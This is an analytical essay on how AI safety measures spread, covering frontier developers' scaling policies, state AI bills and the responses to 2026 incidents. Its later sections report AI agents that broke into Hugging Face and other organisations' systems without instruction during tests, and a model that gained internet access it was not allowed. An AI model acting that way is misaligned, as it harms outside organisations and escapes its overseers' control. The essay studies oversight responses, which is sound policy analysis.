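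Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares, which had begun trading only eleven days earlier, rose on the news. One price movement is weak evidence, and buyers may have been responding to something else, but it does count against the assumption that slowing down always lowers a company's share price.

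### What makes a measure easy to adopt

The American sociologist Everett Rogers spent decades comparing studies of how farmers, doctors and others take up new practices, and identified five attributes of a practice that speed its adoption. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* stresses that adoption depends on how potential adopters perceive these attributes, so a good measure that looks bad to a company will spread slowly. The table applies the five attributes to publishing a written safety policy and promising to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, two measures that frontier developers have considered.

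| Attribute | Meaning | Publishing a safety policy | Promising to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | It seems better than what it replaces | It reassures officials, customers and recruits at little cost | It helps the company only if the danger is real, and rivals gain in the meantime |
| Compatibility | It fits the adopter's values, experience and needs | Companies publish policies on many subjects already | It conflicts with release schedules and investors' expectations |
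| Simplicity | It is easy to understand and use | A small team can write one | Someone has to decide when a model has become too dangerous |
| Trialability | One can try it on a small scale first | The company can revise the policy later | A company can try a short delay, but not an indefinite one |
| Observability | Others can see the results | Anyone can read it | If it works, nothing happens |

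Relative advantage and observability are weak for most safety measures. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) offers a general explanation. Preventive innovations, which require action now to avoid an unwanted condition later, spread rather slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. For example, a company that delays a dangerous model may never learn whether the delay prevented any harm.

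A measure's compatibility with its adopters can also change while the measure stays the same. The Open University gives the example of contraception, whose spread depends heavily on a community's religious beliefs. Similarly, a safety policy may suit a company less after it has sold shares to the public than it did when the founders were recruiting worried researchers.

These attributes are easy to assign once one knows which measure spread. Rogers's theory also works best for people who can decide largely independently of others. A farmer who plants a new kind of maize gets a better harvest whatever his neighbours plant, but the advantage of a pause depends heavily on what rivals do. Still, the table implies that companies should copy the written policy much more readily than the promise to stop, a prediction that could have turned out false.

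### Twelve companies publish a policy

Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In it, the company committed to introducing a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 and ASL-3 were fairly detailed, but the company left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

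OpenAI released a trial version of its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged both companies to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, so some of them may have been responding to that request rather than copying Anthropic.

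Amodei describes how hiring can spread a practice. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method also depends on recruits noticing the practice, so it should work better for published documents than for internal restraints.

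In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point, so the promise to stop spread along with the frameworks, at least on paper.

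Some companies missed the deadline, but many published frameworks. By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Going from one company to twelve in two and a half years is quick compared with the surgical mask, which took more than twenty years to become routine.

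### What the copies require

Counting documents will show wide uptake, but a document may leave the company free to do what it already planned. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, tried to distinguish adopting a document from being bound by it. They classified each provision of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action.

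Coggins and colleagues found many requests and no demands in the framework. The requested systematic evaluations cover three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The researchers compared these with 24 categories of AI risk and found that the framework did not prioritize evaluating 21 of them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can make decisions without it. A board committee oversees those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

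The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company.

Some of this analysis is too harsh. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot require anything because it is "nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every voluntary policy, including a very strict one. They cite a May 2024 announcement as evidence that OpenAI's chief executive helps to lead the board committee, but OpenAI had already reorganised the committee without him that September. They also read the removal of the labels "low" and "medium" as encouragement to release systems of medium capability, whereas OpenAI said it removed the labels because they had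 played no part in its work.

Coggins and colleagues' main finding survives these objections because it depends on who can overrule whom. OpenAI copied the form of a safety policy, with its thresholds and matching safeguards, but kept the power to depart from it. They studied only OpenAI's document, but Anthropic's policy also contained an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's exception appeared six months later. Whether or not OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, both companies had made their restraint depend on what their rivals did.

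### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic's 2023 policy said that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that commitment 29 months later, in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. It also changed safeguards against theft by hostile governments from a requirement for future models to a recommendation for the whole industry.

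Anthropic gave four main reasons, some in its announcement and some in the policy itself:

- The total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.
- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.
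- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade others to act, but the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. A report by RAND, an American research institute, said that the strictest level of security it had defined was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund report another reason. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to look too closely at whether a model had crossed a threshold, and not to declare that it had, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

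Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a shorter explanation, in which the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. This explanation corresponds to a large *l* in the inequality above, but *l* was still a forecast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still says that the situation in which one developer pauses and others race ahead "has not yet arisen". A developer gives up almost nothing by promising to pause while the dangerous model is several years away, and expects to lose more as that model gets closer. Such promises are therefore easy to make early, but their durability is unknown until a developer has to keep them, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened.

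Critics objected that this was exactly when the pledge mattered. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded no company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger because the company would have had to give up a great deal, and that a published report admitting a high risk but justifying release anyway will not alarm people in the same way. They also point out that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should campaign harder for regulation than it had.

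One defence of the change is that the old pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals were careless, so removing it took away less than it seemed from the headlines. Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but decided that an honest statement of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to publish an assessment of its overall risks every three to six months. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if it could do so at similar cost.

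The defence is reasonable, but the change is a large one. The company used to start from strong safeguards and needed a reason to weaken them. Under the new policy it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopts the new policy, each can wait indefinitely for the others to strengthen their safeguards first.

Nine months later, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model for six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. A company evidently doesn't need a pledge to wait. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have cancelled it, so the delay gave everyone else less assurance than a rule that says when the company must stop. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold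 a model back, and the delay had just shown that his company was willing.

### From SB 1047 to the auditors

Meanwhile, state legislators had been trying to require what the companies had promised. They wanted developers of the most powerful models to plan for catastrophic risks and answer to someone outside the company.

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, write a safety plan and undergo yearly outside audits. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Before the bill reached Newsom, Wiener dropped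 a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, but Newsom still vetoed it.

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law a year later with Anthropic's endorsement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It left out the first bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably risky releases. An earlier draft of SB 53 had included audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them. The law mostly lets each developer decide how strict its framework is, and the developer can change it if it publishes its reasons.

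New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on risky releases similar to the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of it with California's approach. The amended act drops the ban and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual fifteen days, and creates an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of it while asking for a federal law.

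In July 2026 Illinois adopted the yearly independent audits that Newsom had vetoed in California in 2024. In September California turned to the people who do such checks, with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, which the non-profit Fathom promoted, began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began as a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way for the public to report misconduct.

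| Measure | Main addition | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plan, shutdown, audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases | The new agency in its first draft |
| SB 53 (2025) | Public framework, with a duty to follow it | Shutdown, audits, ban on risky releases |
| RAISE Act (2025–2026) | Faster incident reports, an oversight office | The ban on risky releases in its first version |
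| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly independent audits | No general ban like SB 1047's |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (as first proposed) | Approved certifiers, registered auditors | Direct limits on releasing models |

### Was the idea early or the design wrong?

Newsom objected to thresholds based on size and cost, but SB 53 kept the size threshold and replaced the one for a model's cost with one for the developer's revenue. This suggests that his objection was not decisive.

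Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a related criticism in *A Moving Target*. He argues that legislators keep writing rules for a technology that has already changed. The European Union, for example, added rules for general-purpose models to a law about particular uses of AI, and then had to adjust those rules too. Leicht thinks it would have been hard to use SB 1047's thresholds to identify the leading models a year later. He may well be right, but that did not stop Newsom from signing SB 53 three months after Leicht's essay appeared.

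Cost was probably the more important difference. By September 2025 the largest developers had already written safety policies, mostly to keep the promise they made in Seoul. A law requiring such a policy added little to *c*, and because it applied to every large developer in the state's market, it removed part of *l*. SB 1047 would have exposed the same companies to penalties for releasing a model that a court later judged too dangerous. The expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto also gave him some political cover.

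The answer therefore differs for each part of the bill. The duty to publish a safety policy could have become law in 2024, since companies were already promising to publish one, but it was delayed because the same bill contained provisions that companies opposed. The design of the ban on risky releases did not suit the politics of 2024 or, judging by New York's experience, of 2025. Wiener's opponents would add that the ban was premature, because nobody could say what evidence would show that a model was reasonably safe. Anthropic's later trouble with its own thresholds partly supports this view.

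Audits are harder to judge. Anthropic says that broad outside review isn't yet feasible because there are no well-established organisations to carry it out, which would make the audit clause of 2024 premature. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help to create such organisations by committing itself to using them. A legal requirement would do the same on a larger scale. Illinois required audits before anyone was sure that auditors would be available, while the two California measures started as attempts to organise a supply of auditors. If the Illinois audits turn out well, the clause was probably workable in 2024 too. If auditors merely approve whatever companies show them, Newsom's veto will have done less harm than it seemed to.

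Leicht also argues that a bill needs a champion, a politician who will spend time on it and wants to be known for it. He thinks champions want a solution that matches the size of the problem, so a senator who is told that AI may be the most dangerous technology in history is unlikely to champion a bill that only adds a reporting requirement. He is just as doubtful about laws that take effect only when models reach some level of capability, because a legislator gets little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

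Wiener is partly a counterexample, since he championed the small version after the large one had failed. But he had a finished bill both times, which fits the broader claim that champions need something ready to propose. Leicht concluded in 2025 that nobody yet knew enough to design comprehensive regulation, and he recommended developing the ideas further before pushing for it. The risk of waiting is that if AI keeps changing faster each year, the right design may be no clearer in three years, and an imperfect law with a way to update it would have offered some protection in the meantime.

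### Money, access and public concern

Khanal and colleagues described many ways large technology companies can influence policy. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested one of them, campaign donations, in an experiment published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that these members were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. This is good evidence that money buys access, but the experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

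Opponents of AI regulation have been willing to spend heavily. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress. The timing suggests that one purpose was to warn other legislators. But heavy spending doesn't always succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though much of the industry supported the moratorium. Leicht thinks the contest was closer than the vote suggests.

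Public concern can move legislators when it reaches them directly. In a 2011 study in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a random half of state legislators the results of a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole found in 2015 that phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about twelve percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. Neither experiment involved a measure opposed by a rich industry, so both probably overstate what the same effort would achieve against AI companies.

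Most public concern about AI never reaches legislators. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems, although around 60% of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue ranks this low, organised interests mostly decide what happens.

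They then tested which messages might change this. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, drawn from a set of eighteen, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person answered fifteen such questions. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction did worst. Making people choose between messages is better than asking whether they are worried, but it still measures what they say would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative, and nobody checked whether they did. The researchers also favour mobilising the public. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw that worry as a political matter.

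Even a successful campaign might produce different laws from the ones its organisers want, because legislators will write rules about children if that is mostly what they hear about. On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it less than nine months earlier, in January.

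## What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, frontier developers began to disclose that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. By December, OpenAI had twice suspended training, two companies had given outside evaluators access to their internal systems, six had signed an accord at the White House, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. People had been proposing most of this for years. These months are therefore a natural experiment in how a shock affects existing proposals, since some advanced and others did not. The experiment is only partial because much else that could have advanced them changed at the same time.

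### The disclosures

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. OpenAI found on 20 July that a group of its own agents was probably responsible, according to a technical report it published that August. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

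On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

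OpenAI had started searching its records after July, so the rising incident totals don't show that agents became more dangerous during the autumn. Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. The breach mattered mostly as evidence of what more capable agents might do.

### Where the responses came from

Most of the responses had precursors from before 2025. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if safeguards fell behind, but it dropped the pledge five months before the breach. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it might at some point be important for leading developers to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute". That August, Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published the results of a workshop on preventing AI from causing international crises,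 which OpenAI had helped to host. Crisis hotlines came first on their list of measures.

The idea of embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff, is harder to date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a paper of January 2024 and a METR post of January 2025 as earlier arguments that testing a finished model is not enough. In the 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to see a model's internals and how its developer built it, which is close to the later proposal but not identical. The broader idea of outside audits goes back at least to the list that Brundage and his co-authors published in 2020.

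| Measure | Earliest similar proposal found | First uptake | Lag | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending training after a safety failure | September 2023 | OpenAI, August 2026 | 35 months | None |
| Embedded evaluators | January 2024 | Anthropic, October 2026 | 33 months | Only the companies' agreements with evaluators |
| Tools for slowing AI development, the request in "Pacing the Frontier" | February 2023 | None found by early December 2026 | 45 months so far | None |
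| Outside checks on safety controls, in the White House Accord | April 2020 | Six companies, September 2026; a narrower pledge in July 2023 | 77 months, or 39 to the narrower pledge | None |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | August 2023 | Agreed in September 2026 | 37 months | A political agreement |

These lags are minimums, and the table generously counts an agreement to build the US–China channel as uptake.

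### What became of each measure

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It paused training again for 11 days after the September incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the second pause it set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.

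Embedded evaluators arrived quickly once a company had promised them. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea on 12 September, and Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, and the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. By 15 October a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR was to publish its assessments.

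OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each has a defined job; Apollo's is to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

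The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (the "thezvi" of earlier sections) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He was glad of the programme and hoped it would lead to fuller access. But the Accord had given OpenAI an easier standard to meet, so although it was meant to spread outside evaluation, it may have helped OpenAI do less of it than Altman had offered.

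President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a testing method. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little unfair, since outside evaluation is more than self-policing. But each company chooses its own evaluator, and nobody can penalise it for choosing a lenient one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

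The two governments announced the incident channel on 25 and 26 September in nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese wrote "AI". Such a channel could let one government assure the other that an intrusion by runaway agents was not a deliberate attack. In mid-November the channel was still mostly an idea. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

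Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is accurate, this agreement is broader than the one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

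### From a pause to an option to pause

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and a few researchers at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of the three companies announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

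In October 2025, the institute made a stronger demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures, but the leading companies continued their work.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, twelve days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Its signatories, who were employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text, stresses that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate change of speed.

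| | Pause letter, March 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Amodei's plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Build the means to slow development later | Slow the growth of capabilities, beginning with embedded evaluators |
| Addressed to | Laboratories, then governments | The US government | Companies, then democratic governments, then authoritarian ones |
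| Support | Many academics and technologists, few from the leading companies | More than 1,300 employees; OpenAI and Anthropic as companies | Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in general terms |
| Company response | No announced pause at the three leaders | Endorsements | Evaluators at Anthropic and, with less access, at OpenAI |

The argument about when to pace AI had moved slowly since Altman's sentence of February 2023. The pause letter quoted that sentence, agreed with it, and said the time he had in mind was "now". Forty-one months later, OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter and said that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI.

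The milder request also explains some of the difference in support. A company that stopped training in 2023 would have lost ground to its rivals, while one that endorses research into a future slowdown loses almost nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the mildness of the 2026 letter, including its opening promise of a "dramatically better future". Mowshowitz replied that the letter was worded so that many people could sign it, even if they doubted that a slowdown was needed. Both are right, so a signature doesn't necessarily show support for slowing down.

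Another explanation, from Amodei, is that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks even an extra year or two spent studying current models would be worthwhile. His argument that a pause was premature is fairly convincing for research that studies the models themselves.

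But the 2023 signatories wanted time for other work too. They asked for shared safety protocols audited by outside experts, and for governments to track large pools of computing power. Work on both could begin before anyone had a deceptive model to study. These requests did better than the main one. An American rule on reporting large training runs followed a little over seven months after the letter, and outside evaluation spread slowly over the next three years. Amodei also had a commercial reason to dislike the letter's timing, since Anthropic had released its first Claude model eight days before it.

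### Those who refused

Trump rejected a slowdown, replying to Amodei's essay that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Two months later in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

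Xi's appeal did not endorse Amodei's plan either. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, had called that plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. The United States tightened those restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to the two countries' détente.

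Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He implied that companies don't need a collective slowdown if they can hold back models that worry them. He signed the Accord two weeks later, so he accepted outside checks but not a limit on speed. His argument depends on companies holding back even when a delay is expensive, and one delay at a company that trailed the leaders is little evidence that they will.

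Musk's support for Amodei was also limited. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wrote that Amodei was right but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the danger that prompted the debate, because OpenAI's agents caused the July breach during an internal test.

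Even companies willing to slow down face a legal obstacle. Amodei noted that some agreements between developers to do so would need government support, and an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter mentioned competition law. In November Amodei asked for legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning limits on letting AI systems build their successors without human control, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. None of the five measures in the table gave anyone outside a company the power to limit how fast it developed AI.

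### Why these measures, and why then

The incidents explain the training pauses best. The second pause began within days of the September breach. OpenAI spent it repairing the kind of weakness the breach had exposed, and ended it once satisfied with the repairs. It is hard to see what else could have caused this sequence.

The incidents are a weaker explanation for the rest of what changed. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and he put the faster progress of AI, which he thought had begun that summer, ahead of the Hugging Face breach. The employees' letter does not mention the breach. Its stated concern is the automation of AI research, which Anthropic had warned about in June. The organisers had gathered 1,134 signatures by the day of publication, and OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum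 grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That work probably began before OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, which happened only eight days before the letter was published.

Governments had started to act before July as well. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reported from a conference held before the breach that a "regulatory winter" seemed to be giving way to spring. The reason was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of weaknesses in important software. Trump had just signed an executive order on the cybersecurity of frontier models. Some of the change after July may only have continued this trend, which makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable.

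However, the incidents were not really a separate cause from rising capability, because agents had to become much better at hacking before they could break into real companies in 2026. Anthropic's models had already breached an outside organisation by April. If OpenAI had configured its July test properly, another developer might well have had a similar incident a few months later.

Employee pressure is harder to assess. Mowshowitz gives estimates by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who signed:

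| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Anthropic had the highest share and went furthest with evaluators, which would fit with staff having pushed their employers, but its culture could explain both. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed the letter, so it looks more like an agreement between managers and staff than a revolt. About a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous, according to the list copied by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that some of them did not feel entirely free to speak. Alberto gives more weight to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left with a public warning shortly before Amodei's essay, and thinks it brought safety worries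 into the mainstream.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of the companies' motives. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race benefits whoever is ahead. Commercial interest also fits the results fairly well, since companies accepted measures that reassured the public and declined to bind themselves to anything that could make them lose their lead. But reassurance was valuable in 2023 too, when the companies had no embedded evaluators, so something had since made the public harder to reassure.

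Legal danger is part of that. OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew by the end of July that the company would probably end up in court for attacking others' computers. California sued OpenAI in the same week that it announced its evaluators, but the suit cannot have prompted the idea, because Altman had promised evaluators two months before and agreements with four organisations take time to negotiate.

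Having a design ready also helped. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the company knew whom to ask, and it could draw on the precedent of financial regulators, who sometimes station officials inside banks. Without that preparation, Anthropic could hardly have gone from a promise to a working arrangement in 33 days. Preparation was not enough by itself, because the argument for deeper access had been available since January 2024. The breach gave supporters of deeper access a better argument. Apollo could now say that testing finished models would have missed the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it became one of OpenAI's assessors seven weeks later, but the reasoning is sound.

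The dates are some evidence that the breach affected adoption. Suppose embedded evaluators had a constant 1-in-33 chance of being adopted each month after January 2024, which matches the time they actually took. The chance of adoption in any particular three months would be about 9%, so one adoption in the three months after the breach would be unremarkable. Several measures advancing together are harder to explain by chance, although they were not independent, because the same few companies made most of the decisions and watched one another. A list of responses to the breach would also, by definition, include only measures that came after it.

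Something probably did speed up adoption in the middle of 2026, but a breach, a jump in capability, a share offering and a resignation all fell within about three months, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. A proper experiment would need a second frontier industry with the same models and politics but no breach. The nearest available comparison is between companies. OpenAI had the worse incident, but Anthropic gave its evaluators more, which is hard to explain by the incidents alone.

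### Using a crisis

Some campaigners conclude that they should prepare for future incidents and publicise those that best support their proposals. The July breach suited this purpose fairly poorly because its victim was another AI company. An attack that closed a hospital or an airport would have made the danger obvious to people who had never heard of Hugging Face. Simon MacDougall, who led the panel that Bracy reported on, said beforehand that the biggest event does not always produce new regulation, and that timing, public pressure and the press also matter. The panel discussed attacks by AI, harm to children and failures in banking or other critical infrastructure as possible shocks. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University thought society had a very low tolerance for harm to children.

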